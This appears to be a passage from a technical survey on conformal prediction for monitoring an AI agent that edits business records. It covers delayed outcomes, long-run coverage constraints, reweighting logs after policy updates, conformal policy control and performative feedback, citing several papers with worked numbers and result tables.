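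The controller's settings affect width more than coverage. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 versions of the controller on the same simulated data, and coverage ranged only from 90.1% to 90.9%. The average width was 0.360 for a standard version and 0.348 for the narrowest version with at least 90% coverage, though one could identify that version only in hindsight. Their method, which combines all the versions and adjusts their weights over time, achieved 0.352.

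Another weakness of ACI is that it treats a narrow miss and a huge one alike. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that depends on how far the score was from the threshold. The term shrinks again for extreme scores, so that a single outlier can't move the threshold too far. In the paper's experiments on stock prices, electricity demand and temperatures, this gave narrower sets with coverage close to the target.

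They also prove that, under certain conditions, at most one of any ten consecutive outcomes is a breach when α = 0.1. This would rule out clusters of breaches, but one condition is that η is more than 20 times the largest possible score. A single breach then raises the threshold above every possible score, so the guarantee relies on envelopes that contain every possible outcome.

### Late outcomes and longer forecasts

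ACI assumes that the company knows the outcome of one episode before it issues the envelope for the next. If five episodes always run at the same time, each outcome arrives too late for the next four envelopes. El Halabi and Brandt study a version of ACI in which the outcome of episode 1 sets the level for episode 6, episode 2 for episode 7, and so on. This amounts to five separate runs of ACI, each with a fifth of the data, so the bound becomes 5 × 181/T. After 10,000 episodes, it is 9 percentage points instead of 1.8. After an abrupt change, each run needs its own 23 breaches before its envelopes become infinite, for a total of 115.

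If the company updates a single level whenever an outcome arrives, that level reacts after 27 breaches in the same situation. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) analyzes such updates. If outcomes arrive up to D rounds late, only the terms for the size of a single update grow by a factor of D, and those terms are small when γ is small.

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the forecast errors, which for a simple autoregressive series is the time their correlation takes to fall to 37%. If each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus noise, the memory is about 20 outcomes, so much of the information remains after a delay of 5. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory explained the quality of the intervals well for series of this kind, but less well when the size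 of the errors varied over time or switched between regimes.

A forecast several steps ahead can't be checked until those steps have passed. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, extend quantile tracking and conformal PID control to these forecasts. For quantile tracking with η equal to a tenth of the largest possible score and a starting threshold of zero, their bound on the gap for each side of the interval is (10+h)/n, where h is the number of steps ahead and n is the number of forecasts checked. Forecasting seven steps ahead instead of one therefore raises the bound only from 11/n to 17/n.

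Their main method also uses the relationship between errors at different forecast distances, since a forecast that is too low for tomorrow is often too low for the day after. On daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, this made intervals 19% narrower at three days and 22% narrower at seven days than the multi-step version of conformal PID control.

The guarantee holds separately for each forecast distance, not for a whole seven-day path. Scoring each window by its largest scaled error would give a guarantee for the whole path, but the company would then learn each outcome only at the end of the window.

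### The price of long-run coverage

A constant step size keeps the threshold moving even when behavior is stable. For independent episodes and γ = 0.005, the breach probability typically fluctuates by about 1.5 percentage points around its target. But *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that coverage at single times repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100%, because chance eventually produces a long enough run of breaches or covered outcomes.

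The paper's solution is to shrink the steps over time. When quantile tracking uses a step size of c/t^(1−β) at time t, with β between 0 and 1, the breach rate after T outcomes is within a constant times T^(−β) of its target. If β is below 1/2 and episodes are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold also converges to the correct value. However, smaller steps make the threshold respond more slowly to later changes. With β = 0.4, the step size after 10,000 episodes is 0.4% of its initial value.

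In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (November 2026), Gui, Barber and Ma worked out how much long-run control a method can guarantee without harming its coverage when behavior is stable. They consider methods that keep the gap between the breach rate and its target below κT^(−β) at every time T, for every possible sequence of outcomes, where κ is a constant of at least 1/2. They then suppose that the data are independent draws from one distribution. The error in each episode is the difference between the current envelope's true coverage and the target, and they add up these errors over time.

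Split conformal prediction, recalibrated on all past scores, accumulates a total error of order √T. No method can do better than this in general, since every method has to learn the distribution from data. Gui and colleagues prove that the best achievable order under the long-run constraint is

T^max(1/2, β)

The constraint therefore costs nothing in rate up to β = 1/2. Beyond that, it has an unavoidable price.

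The reason is that the number of breaches varies by chance even with a perfect envelope. If every episode has exactly a 10% chance of a breach, the number of breaches after 10,000 episodes has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the constraint allows a deviation of 315, which chance alone will practically never produce. With β = 0.7, it allows only 8. A perfect envelope would soon violate this limit, so the method has to replace it repeatedly with one that is too wide or too narrow. The frequency of these replacements is inversely proportional to the allowed deviation, which is of order T^(1−β), so their number over T episodes is of order T/T^(1−β) = T^β. They are necessary even if the true distribution is known.

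Truncated split conformal prediction achieves the best possible order. If a breach in the next episode would push the accumulated gap above its upper limit, the method issues an envelope that contains everything. If coverage would push the gap below its lower limit, it issues an empty envelope. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary split conformal envelope. It calibrates on every score, including those from episodes in which it intervened. For β below 1/2, the expected number of outcomes that these interventions change stays below a fixed constant, however long the record becomes. With β = 0.7 and κ = 0.5, by contrast, about 3% of envelopes around the 10,000th episode would have to contain everything, and about 0.3% would have to be empty.

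Standard adaptive updates do worse because they move the threshold after every outcome, even when the constraint is not at risk of being violated. The threshold fluctuates around its correct value by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size. These fluctuations add up to a total error of order T^((1+β)/2), which is larger than the best possible order for every β between 0 and 1. The table shows how much the total error grows when the record is 100 times longer. A factor of 100 means the average error per episode doesn't shrink.

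| β | Truncated split conformal | Adaptive updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 (constant steps) | 100 | 100 |

In simulations with 250,000 outcomes and 500 repetitions, both methods followed these rates closely for β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The adaptive updates accumulated more error in all three cases.

A company with a few thousand episodes loses little by choosing β = 1/2. With κ = 0.5, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points after 500 episodes and 0.5 after 10,000. For ACI with a step size of 0.005, the corresponding bounds are 36 and 1.8 points. ACI's bound shrinks faster, but becomes smaller only after about 131,000 episodes.

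Stricter constraints can require very wide envelopes from the start. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers the rule that, at every point in time, at most a tenth of the outcomes so far may be breaches. Under this rule, none of the first nine outcomes can be a breach, so without assumptions about the agent, the first nine envelopes have to contain every possible outcome.

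Truncation is less useful when behavior changes. If the new model breaches every split conformal envelope, the accumulated gap soon reaches its limit, and most envelopes then contain everything until the log has enough episodes of the new behavior. The long-run constraint holds, but the operator learns almost nothing from the envelopes. Because the constraint holds for any underlying envelope, the company can also truncate a method that adapts faster, such as one that gives recent episodes more weight. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep envelopes informative under drift while enforcing the constraint.

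## Correcting for a known change in the agent's policy

Adaptive methods respond to new behavior only after it has caused breaches. When the company updates the agent, it can correct the envelope beforehand if it can compute the probability of each action under both the old and the new policy. It gives more weight to logged episodes that the new agent is more likely to produce than the old one was.

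In the product formula for the probability of a trajectory, such an update changes only the policy factors. The task probabilities and the environment's responses stay the same, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a trajectory τ is under the new policy than under the old one:

r(τ) = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

To compute this ratio, the company needs the logged histories and actions, but not a model of its database or staff. If employees or other software start responding differently to the same actions, the environment factor also changes, and the ratio no longer corrects for the whole change.

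### The weighted threshold

Suppose the company shuffles the 199 logged trajectories together with the new one. If trajectory zᵢ is the new one, the probability of the whole collection is P_new(zᵢ) times the product of P_old over the other 199. This equals r(zᵢ) times the product of P_old over all 200, and that product is the same whichever trajectory is new. Therefore

P(zᵢ is the new trajectory) = r(zᵢ) / (r(z₁) + … + r(z₂₀₀))

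If the policy hasn't changed, every ratio is 1 and each trajectory has a probability of 1/200, as in the original rank argument. Otherwise, the company uses the trajectories' probabilities as the normalized weights in the threshold rule for drifting records. The probability of a breach is then at most α.

These weights, unlike weights by age, depend on what the agent did, and the new trajectory has its own weight. The company must therefore compute a separate threshold q(τ) for each possible trajectory τ, and the envelope contains every τ whose score is at most q(τ). The calculation is simpler under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the response to a given input does not. The ratio then depends only on the input, so the company knows the threshold before the episode starts. Tibshirani and colleagues developed the weighted method for this case in 2019.

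For example, suppose the old agent used a bulk-editing tool in 10% of episodes and the new one uses it in 30%. The ratio is 3 for episodes with the tool and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for the others. The log has 20 episodes with the tool, and all of them score higher than the other 179. The ordinary threshold for α = 0.1 is the lowest of the 20 scores, so nearly every new episode with the tool is a breach and coverage falls to about 71%. Weighting the logged episodes by these ratios raises the threshold for a new episode with the tool to the 15th lowest of the 20 scores, which brings coverage to about 91%.

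The method requires overlap, meaning the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one may take. If the update adds a tool that the old agent never had, the log contains no runs that use it, so weighting the logged runs cannot account for the tool's effects.

### Exact and estimated ratios

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) applies this weighting to contextual bandits, where an agent sees a context x, takes one action and receives an outcome y. Off-policy prediction uses data from an old policy to predict outcomes under a new one.

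They predict only the outcome, so their ratio compares the probability of y given x under the two policies. This ratio is the average of the action ratios over all the ways the old policy could have produced y. It varies less than the action ratios, but calculating it requires the probability of each outcome given each action, which usually has to be estimated. An operator who logs every action can avoid this estimation by using the action ratios directly, even if the score depends only on the outcome.

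With exact ratios, coverage is at least 1−α for any number of calibration points. With estimated ratios, Taufiq and colleagues prove that it is at least

1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ − w|

where w is the true ratio, ŵ is the estimate, and the average is over data from the old policy. If the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, coverage may fall by up to 5 percentage points. The company can't observe this error, so in practice the target holds only asymptotically, and only if the estimates converge to the true ratios. The paper's result on coverage for each individual context is also asymptotic. It requires accurate estimates of the outcome's quantiles under a policy that has never run, which the researchers call a rather strong assumption.

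They tested the method on simulated data with four possible actions, 5,000 calibration points and a 90% target. The table gives average coverage over ten runs, with average interval width in parentheses.

| Method | No policy change | Moderate change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 90% (9.0) | 87% (9.0) | 85% (9.0) |
| Weighted, exact ratios | 90% (8.9) | 90% (9.3) | 90% (9.6) |
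| Weighted, estimated ratios | 90% (9.1) | 90% (9.5) | 91% (10.0) |
| Outcome model without calibration | 90% (8.8) | 88% (8.9) | 87% (8.3) |

The last two rows use the same estimated outcome model. Its errors reduced coverage when it produced the intervals directly, but not when it only supplied the weights. Ignoring a policy change can also make prediction sets too large. On a dataset of website recommendations, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction rose from 91% to 96% as the new policy became more different from the old one.

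*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the method to agents that take many actions. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The extended method predicts the total reward of a run from its starting state, and its guarantees have the same form. Exact ratios give the full target coverage in finite samples, while estimated ratios can lower coverage by up to half their average error. That error can be much larger here, because a 1% error in each step's ratio can compound to 64% over 50 steps.

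They also point out that the usual score centers the interval on the old policy's predicted reward. If the new agent typically changes 100 more records than the old one, a symmetric interval that extends far enough up to cover the difference must extend just as far down. They instead set separate thresholds for errors above and below the prediction, each at level α/2, which preserves the guarantee by the union bound.

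In a system of several agents, the ratio is the product of the ratios of all agents whose policies changed. If the company updates only one of three agents, the factors for the other two cancel, as long as they respond to a given history as before. The finite-sample guarantee then requires exact action probabilities only for the updated agent. If another firm operates and updates one of the agents, the company has to estimate that agent's ratio, and the error in that estimate lowers the guaranteed coverage.

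### How long episodes use up the log

Foffano and colleagues name long horizons as a main difficulty. The ratio for an episode is a product of one factor per step, so the ratios become very uneven across episodes as episodes get longer. A few logged episodes may then have most of the total weight.

The effective sample size introduced for drifting records measures this loss. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Under the old policy, the ratio r averages 1, so n episodes have an effective sample size of about n / E[r²]. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 at each step, independently of the other steps, then E[r²] for a 50-step episode is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, and a log of 1,000 such episodes has an effective sample size of about 87.

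An average of 1.05 corresponds to a fairly small update. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, the new policy chooses one of them 61% of the time. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes after updates of different sizes.

| Average squared ratio per step | New probabilities of the two actions | Worth after 10 steps | Worth after 50 steps |
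|---|---|---|---|
| 1.014 | 56% and 44% | 870 | 500 |
| 1.05 | 61% and 39% | 610 | 87 |
| 1.2 | 72% and 28% | 160 | 0.1 |

A value below 1 means the log is practically useless. The guarantee still holds, but only because most envelopes become infinite. New runs tend to have high ratios because they come from the new policy, which favors such runs. In the 72% case, a typical new run has a ratio of about 150, while the 1,000 logged ratios usually add up to less than 1,000. At α = 0.1, the threshold is infinite whenever the new run holds more than a tenth of the total weight, which would happen for more than half of new runs.

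Updating several agents at once makes this worse. If three agents each have an average squared ratio of 1.05 per step and act independently, the product across all three agents and 50 steps is about 1,500, so 1,000 episodes give an effective sample size of less than one.

A company that runs ten episodes a day can collect 87 new ones in nine days. For long episodes, reweighting is therefore most useful when the update is very small or when running the new agent without a valid envelope would be dangerous. The company could also predict only a summary, such as the final record count. The ratio for a summary varies less, but the company would have to estimate it.

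### When the log influences the new policy

The weighted threshold assumes that the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration episodes. This assumption fails if the company trains the updated agent on the same 199 episodes it uses for calibration. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift, where the new input depends on the old data but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

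Their main example is protein design. An engineer measures a property such as fluorescence for a set of proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses it to choose a new protein with a high predicted value. High predictions are partly due to chance errors in the data, so the model is likely to be less accurate for the chosen protein than for the earlier ones.

The shuffling argument still works, but each data point needs its own ratio. If point i were the new one, the engineer would have trained the model on all the other points, including the one that is actually new. The weight of point i is therefore

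wᵢ ∝ p_new(xᵢ; all points except i) / p_old(xᵢ)

where p_new is the distribution of inputs that the design procedure would produce from those points. Computing this exactly generally requires training a new model for every point and every candidate outcome. For 199 points and 100 candidate outcomes, that means 20,000 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, two common prediction methods, Fannjiang and colleagues reduce the number to 200.

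They tested the method on a dataset of 8,192 protein variants whose fluorescence values were all available. In 2,000 trials per setting with a 90% target, coverage for blue fluorescence reached at most 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But with the smallest training sets and the most aggressive search for bright proteins, many intervals contained the entire range of measured values, which correctly reflected how little information the data provided about the chosen proteins.

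Splitting the data avoids the extra computation. If the company trains the new agent on one set of episodes and calibrates on another, the new policy does not depend on the calibration set, and the simpler ratios are valid. Fannjiang and colleagues split the data this way in a second experiment on proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Coverage was close to 90% at every setting, but at the most aggressive one, more than 17% of the designed proteins received an infinite prediction set.

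### Valid coverage for any distribution

An agent that learns continually may change after every episode, using everything in the log. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that even this doesn't rule out exact coverage. Let f be the joint density of all n+1 episodes in order. Given the shuffled collection, the probability that zᵢ came last is

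(sum of f over all orders that end with zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orders)

These probabilities are valid weights for any f because the formula uses only the definition of conditional probability. Exchangeability is the special case in which f has the same value for every ordering of the data.

The general formula is impractical for two reasons. With 199 logged episodes, there are 200! orders, or about 10³⁷⁵. The company would also have to know f, and if it did, it could build an envelope from f without conformal prediction.

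The calculation becomes feasible when most of f doesn't depend on the order. If the environment responds to a given action in the same way throughout, the environment's factors cancel, leaving only the agent's choice probabilities, which the company knows. If the first 199 episodes are independent and the agent then learns after each new one, the weights for the fifth new episode still involve about 3 × 10¹¹ combinations. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the most recent episodes. Keeping the latest two reduces the number of combinations to about 41,000, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

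In simulated protein design with a neural network, versions with three or four factors kept coverage at its target for all ten design steps, while unweighted and one-step methods fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinite. In active learning experiments, where a model chooses the data points it would learn the most from, a three-factor version maintained coverage for 70 steps, while adaptive conformal inference did not.

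### Why choosing a policy with the log is different

All these methods predict what a given policy will do. The company may instead want to use the envelope to decide how far it can safely change the agent. It could estimate the breach rate for 20 candidate policies and choose the most ambitious one whose estimate is below 10%.

Using the calibration log to choose the new policy voids the ordinary guarantee. Suppose that all 20 candidates have a true breach rate of 12%, and that each estimate is based on the equivalent of 87 episodes. The standard deviation of each estimate is about 3.5 percentage points, so each candidate has a 28% chance of appearing to meet the 10% target. If the estimates were independent, at least one candidate would almost certainly pass. Estimates from the same log are correlated, which makes this less likely, but the choice still favors policies whose risk is underestimated.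 In terms of the shuffling argument, the new policy depends on the calibration scores, and the ordinary ratios don't account for that dependence.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy π₀, such as the agent the company already uses, and an optimized policy π₁ that may be unsafe. The user specifies a loss between 0 and a maximum B for each action, and an acceptable average loss α. The safe policy's average loss must already be at most α.

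**Capping the ratio.** The method blends the two policies with a cap β on the likelihood ratio:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) )

The method lowers the probability of any action that the optimized policy is much more likely to take than the safe policy is, then divides all the probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. The table shows the effect for an agent with three possible actions.

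| Policy | Single edits | Bulk edits | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 2 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| β = 5 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Optimized policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |

For each candidate cap β, the method estimates the average loss by reweighting logged actions with the likelihood ratio for π_β. The estimate also includes a hypothetical new action with the maximum loss B and the highest weight any action could have. The method starts with the smallest β, which gives the safe policy, and raises β until the estimate exceeds α. It chooses the last cap before that happens, so the estimate is also at most α for every smaller cap.

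To sample from the blended policy, the agent draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π₁). Otherwise it draws again. With β = 2 in the example, it accepts all single edits, 45% of bulk edits and 10% of deletions, which together make up 60% of all draws. This rejection sampling is exact and requires no retraining, so the company can change α later.

### What the guarantee assumes

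The chosen cap still depends on the log. Prinster and colleagues account for this with a stability term ε, the average relative change in the cap when one calibration point replaces another. They prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B−α) · ε

For losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, a cap that changes by 5% on average gives a limit of 14.5%. The limit stays within one percentage point of the target only if the cap changes by no more than about 1.1% on average. This stability can't be assumed. For a related method that calibrates a loss threshold, the paper constructs an example that lacks this stability and has an average loss 50% above its target.

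The theorem also assumes that the environment and the task distribution stay the same, that the policies overlap, and that the safe policy passes the calibration test. It requires exact weights, which again take too much computation after several updates. In practice, the method treats past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies and estimates the highest possible weight from a sample. The experiments therefore test an approximation of the theorem's procedure.

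The paper's main text reports three experiments, but the first tests only the related method for loss thresholds. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

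The second experiment used policy control for active learning on three datasets, with a 20% limit on the rate of constraint violations. The method met this limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit, possibly because the learner wasted fewer samples on unusable data.

In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. Policy control reduced this rate to the chosen limits. It also slightly improved the best results, but only with limits above 60%. Limits that high are useful when an invalid proposal only wastes a test, but they would be far too loose for an agent that edits business records.

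### Using a breach as the loss

The company can use conformal policy control to limit more than the frequency of unusual behavior, because the method limits an average loss. If the loss is the share of audit fields an episode overwrites, the method limits average damage. But the average can be low even when rare episodes cause severe damage.

The loss can also be 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, which makes the average loss the breach probability. The envelope then stays fixed and the agent changes to fit it, the reverse of how the rest of conformal prediction works. The company has to construct the envelope from separate data, because otherwise the losses would depend on the calibration set in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

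The safe policy's true breach rate should be somewhat below α. At the smallest cap, all weights are equal, so with 199 episodes and α = 0.1, the test allows at most 19 breaches in the log. A safe policy with a true breach rate of exactly 10% would fail the test about half the time. The method would then keep the safe policy, but the theorem assumes that the safe policy passes. A safe policy that breaches in 5% of episodes would nearly always pass and leave room for the new policy to differ from it.

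Whether a breach occurs in a 50-step episode depends on the whole episode, so the company has to treat the entire sequence of actions as a single action. Capping the ratio for the sequence also keeps the logged episodes useful. In the earlier example where the new policy chooses one of two actions 72% of the time, a cap of β = 2 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes from 0.1 to about 100. But the agent has to discard about six of every seven sequences it draws from the optimized policy, and its behavior stays much closer to the safe policy's.

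The company can discard a sequence only before it has any effect, so it would have to run each episode on a copy of the database first and apply the changes only if it accepts the run. It could instead cap the ratio at each step, but small changes in the cap would compound over the steps. If replacing one calibration episode changes the cap by 1%, the probability of a 50-step sequence may change by up to 64%. With α = 0.1, the paper's general bound would then allow a breach rate of 68%.

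## When the envelope changes the behavior it predicts

Reweighting a log for a new policy works only if the tasks and the environment's responses stay the same. An envelope that people act on can change both. In the earlier example, the company halted every breach and asked for an explanation, so employees began to split large merges into small ones. If the company recalibrates on the behavior that the first envelope caused, the new envelope is narrower, so it halts more work and leads employees to split merges further.

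Likelihood ratios can't correct for this, because the company doesn't know how employees' choices depend on the threshold. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run coverage even when people react to the envelope, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for the next episode. A more demanding goal is an envelope with the right coverage for the behavior it causes.

### Stable points

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They treat the data distribution as a function of the deployed model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model.

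The company's threshold q is stable if 90% of episodes score at most q while q is in force. Suppose that under any threshold q, the 90% quantile of the scores is 10 + 0.6q records. The company starts with a threshold of 50 and observes a quantile of 40. It adopts 40 and observes 34, then adopts 34 and observes 30.4. If it continues, the threshold approaches 25, which is stable because 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 25. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 25.

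With other responses, retraining never settles. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least one half and always 1 otherwise, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing.

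A stable model can be less accurate than an unstable one. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each further point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the true probability. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches the true probability. But a prediction of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the true probability is then only 77%, because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable. A stable envelope has the right coverage, but it may be wide, and the behavior it sustains may be harmful. For instance, if overseers approve everything inside the envelope without looking, employees may become careless with large merges, and the envelope will widen to include the results.

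### Recalibrating until behavior settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply repeated recalibration to vehicles that react to one another. A neural network predicts where the other vehicles will be over the next ten steps. The planner then keeps its vehicle at least a calibrated distance from each predicted position. The method repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the planner with the current distances, which start at zero.
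2. Collect new runs.
3. For each number of steps ahead, score every run by its largest prediction error and take the score at the usual conformal rank, q̂.
4. Replace the old distance q with (1−λ)q + λq̂, where the weight λ is between 0 and 1.

The loop stops when the distances barely change. A smaller λ gives more smoothing, so behavior changes less from one round to the next.

Binny and Dixit prove convergence for the loop without smoothing. They measure the difference between two distributions of runs by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Let q(D) be the distance calibrated on distribution D, and let D(q) be the distribution that results from deploying q. They assume that

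|q(D₁) − q(D₂)| ≤ a · W(D₁, D₂) and W(D(q₁), D(q₂)) ≤ b · |q₁ − q₂|

One round turns D into D(q(D)). Together, the two inequalities imply that a round multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two starting distributions by at most ab. If ab < 1, the changes from round to round shrink at least geometrically, so their sum is finite and the distributions converge. Only one distribution can be stable, because a round leaves stable distributions unchanged, so the distance between any two of them is at most ab times itself and must be zero.

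The proof ignores sampling error, and its first assumption is stronger than it looks. Binny and Dixit argue that a is at most 1 under mild conditions, but a quantile can jump when very little probability moves. If 90% of scores are 0 and 10% are 100, the 90% quantile is 0. Moving 0.1% of the probability from 0 to 100 raises the quantile to 100, although the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.1. A log of small corrections and large merges could have a similar gap between its low and high scores.

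The experiments compared two versions of the loop, one of which also retrained the neural network in each round, with one-time calibration. Both versions used 250 runs in each of four rounds, while one-time calibration used 1,000 runs at once. In the two-vehicle tests, only one vehicle used an envelope, and the target miss rate was 15%. In the three-vehicle tests, all three used envelopes, and the target was 10%. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

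| Simulation and method | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no envelope | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two vehicles, one-time calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, iterative | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, iterative with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, no envelope | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three vehicles, one-time calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
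| Three vehicles, iterative | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, iterative with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

One-time calibration made the envelope far too wide with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other's way, and far too narrow with three. An operator therefore can't assume that feedback always makes an old envelope too narrow. With three vehicles, recalibration alone brought misses close to the target, but only the version with retraining raised the success rate.

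The miss rates count individual predictions, over all vehicles, numbers of steps ahead and test runs, so they don't measure whole-trajectory coverage.

With three vehicles and no retraining, the loop did not stay near the stable point. The stopping rule ended it after about four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the distances began to swing again, especially with little smoothing. To see how this can happen, suppose the calibrated distance is 5 − 1.5q meters when q is in force, falling as q grows because vehicles that keep farther apart disturb one another less. The stable point is 2 meters, but each round multiplies the deviation from it by −1.5, so 1.8 leads to 2.3 and then 1.55. With smoothing at λ = 0.5, the factor is −0.25 and the loop converges. At λ = 0.9, it is −1.25 and the loop diverges. Smoothing can't make the loop converge if each extra meter of distance adds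 more than a meter of error.

### Coverage before the loop settles

A method that is valid only at the stable point gives no protection on the way there. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, guarantee whole-trajectory coverage after every update by adding a margin for the expected reaction. Let r be the radius now in force and q the radius recalibrated on the latest runs. Suppose that changing the radius by one unit can raise the prediction error in any run by at most κ. The next radius r′ must then satisfy

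r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If q is below r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1+κ). With r = 50, q = 30 and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 34 rather than 30. The extra 4 units cover the reaction to reducing the radius by 16, from 50 to 34.

The researchers simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a 90% coverage target and 1,000 runs per round. Recalibration without the margin had coverage near zero in the early rounds. The initial radius was so large that the car stayed far away and the pedestrian hardly reacted. The recalibrated radius was therefore small, so the car came close and the pedestrian moved aside. With the margin, coverage stayed at its target while the radius shrank and settled.

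In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. The margin again preserved coverage, while the radius fell from 8 meters to about 1 meter. Ignoring the reaction did little harm because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and the distribution shifted only slightly.

The method requires a safe starting radius and a valid value of κ, and the theory guarantees that the radius converges only if κ is below 1/3. Each update's guarantee holds with 95% confidence in these tests, so over ten updates the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten hold. For the record-editing agent, κ may not exist, because if an employee splits a merge as soon as it exceeds the limit, even a tiny change in the limit can change the trajectory abruptly.

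*Performative Risk Control* (2025) also aims for control throughout the process, but it controls an average loss rather than whole-trajectory coverage. It calibrates a threshold step by step, and the paper tests this on credit default predictions.

### How much feedback a guarantee can tolerate

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask how much data a guarantee at the stable point requires. They measure feedback by a sensitivity constant L. If f and g are two predictors and D(f) and D(g) are the distributions they produce, then

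TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g)

where TV is total variation distance and d is a chosen distance between predictors. L depends on that choice. If the company measures d in dozens of records instead of single records, L becomes 12 times as large, so a value of L means little without its units.

Suppose retraining has produced a predictor f̂ within a distance ε of the stable predictor f*. The company deploys f̂, collects new episodes and calibrates the envelope on them. By the transfer theorem, this envelope has coverage of at least 1 − α − Lε at the stable point. This holds because split conformal prediction gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂), the distribution the calibration episodes come from. Moving to D(f*) changes the probability of a breach by at most TV(D(f̂), D(f*)), which is at most Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points.

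The theorem assumes that behavior depends on the predictor but not on the threshold. At the record-editing company, employees react to the threshold, so the final calibration may change their behavior again. The company would have to treat the threshold as part of the predictor, or deploy the final envelope and check it on new episodes.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when feedback is strong (L ≥ 1), no method can guarantee, for every environment with sensitivity L, both the right coverage at the stable point and a set that ever excludes anything. Their abstract gives the result for L > 1, but the theorem and its proof include L = 1.

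The proof compares two nearly identical worlds. Suppose each episode is either a correction or a merge, and the company predicts that a share θ will be merges. In the first world the true share is θ + ε, capped at 1 − ε. In the second it is θ − ε, but never below ε. Repeated retraining leads to almost all merges in the first world and almost all corrections in the second. At the stable point, a useful set must therefore contain only merges in the first world and only corrections in the second. But if ε is one in a million, the company can't reliably tell from 10,000 episodes which world it is in, whatever share it predicts.

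This is a worst case, so some environments with L above 1 may still allow useful envelopes. It also concerns only the end point of the loop. In the example, retraining from θ = 0.5 would take about 500,000 rounds to reach the stable point, and each round would change the distribution by only one in a million. A company that recalibrates regularly could keep nearly exact coverage throughout, although it couldn't predict where the loop would end.

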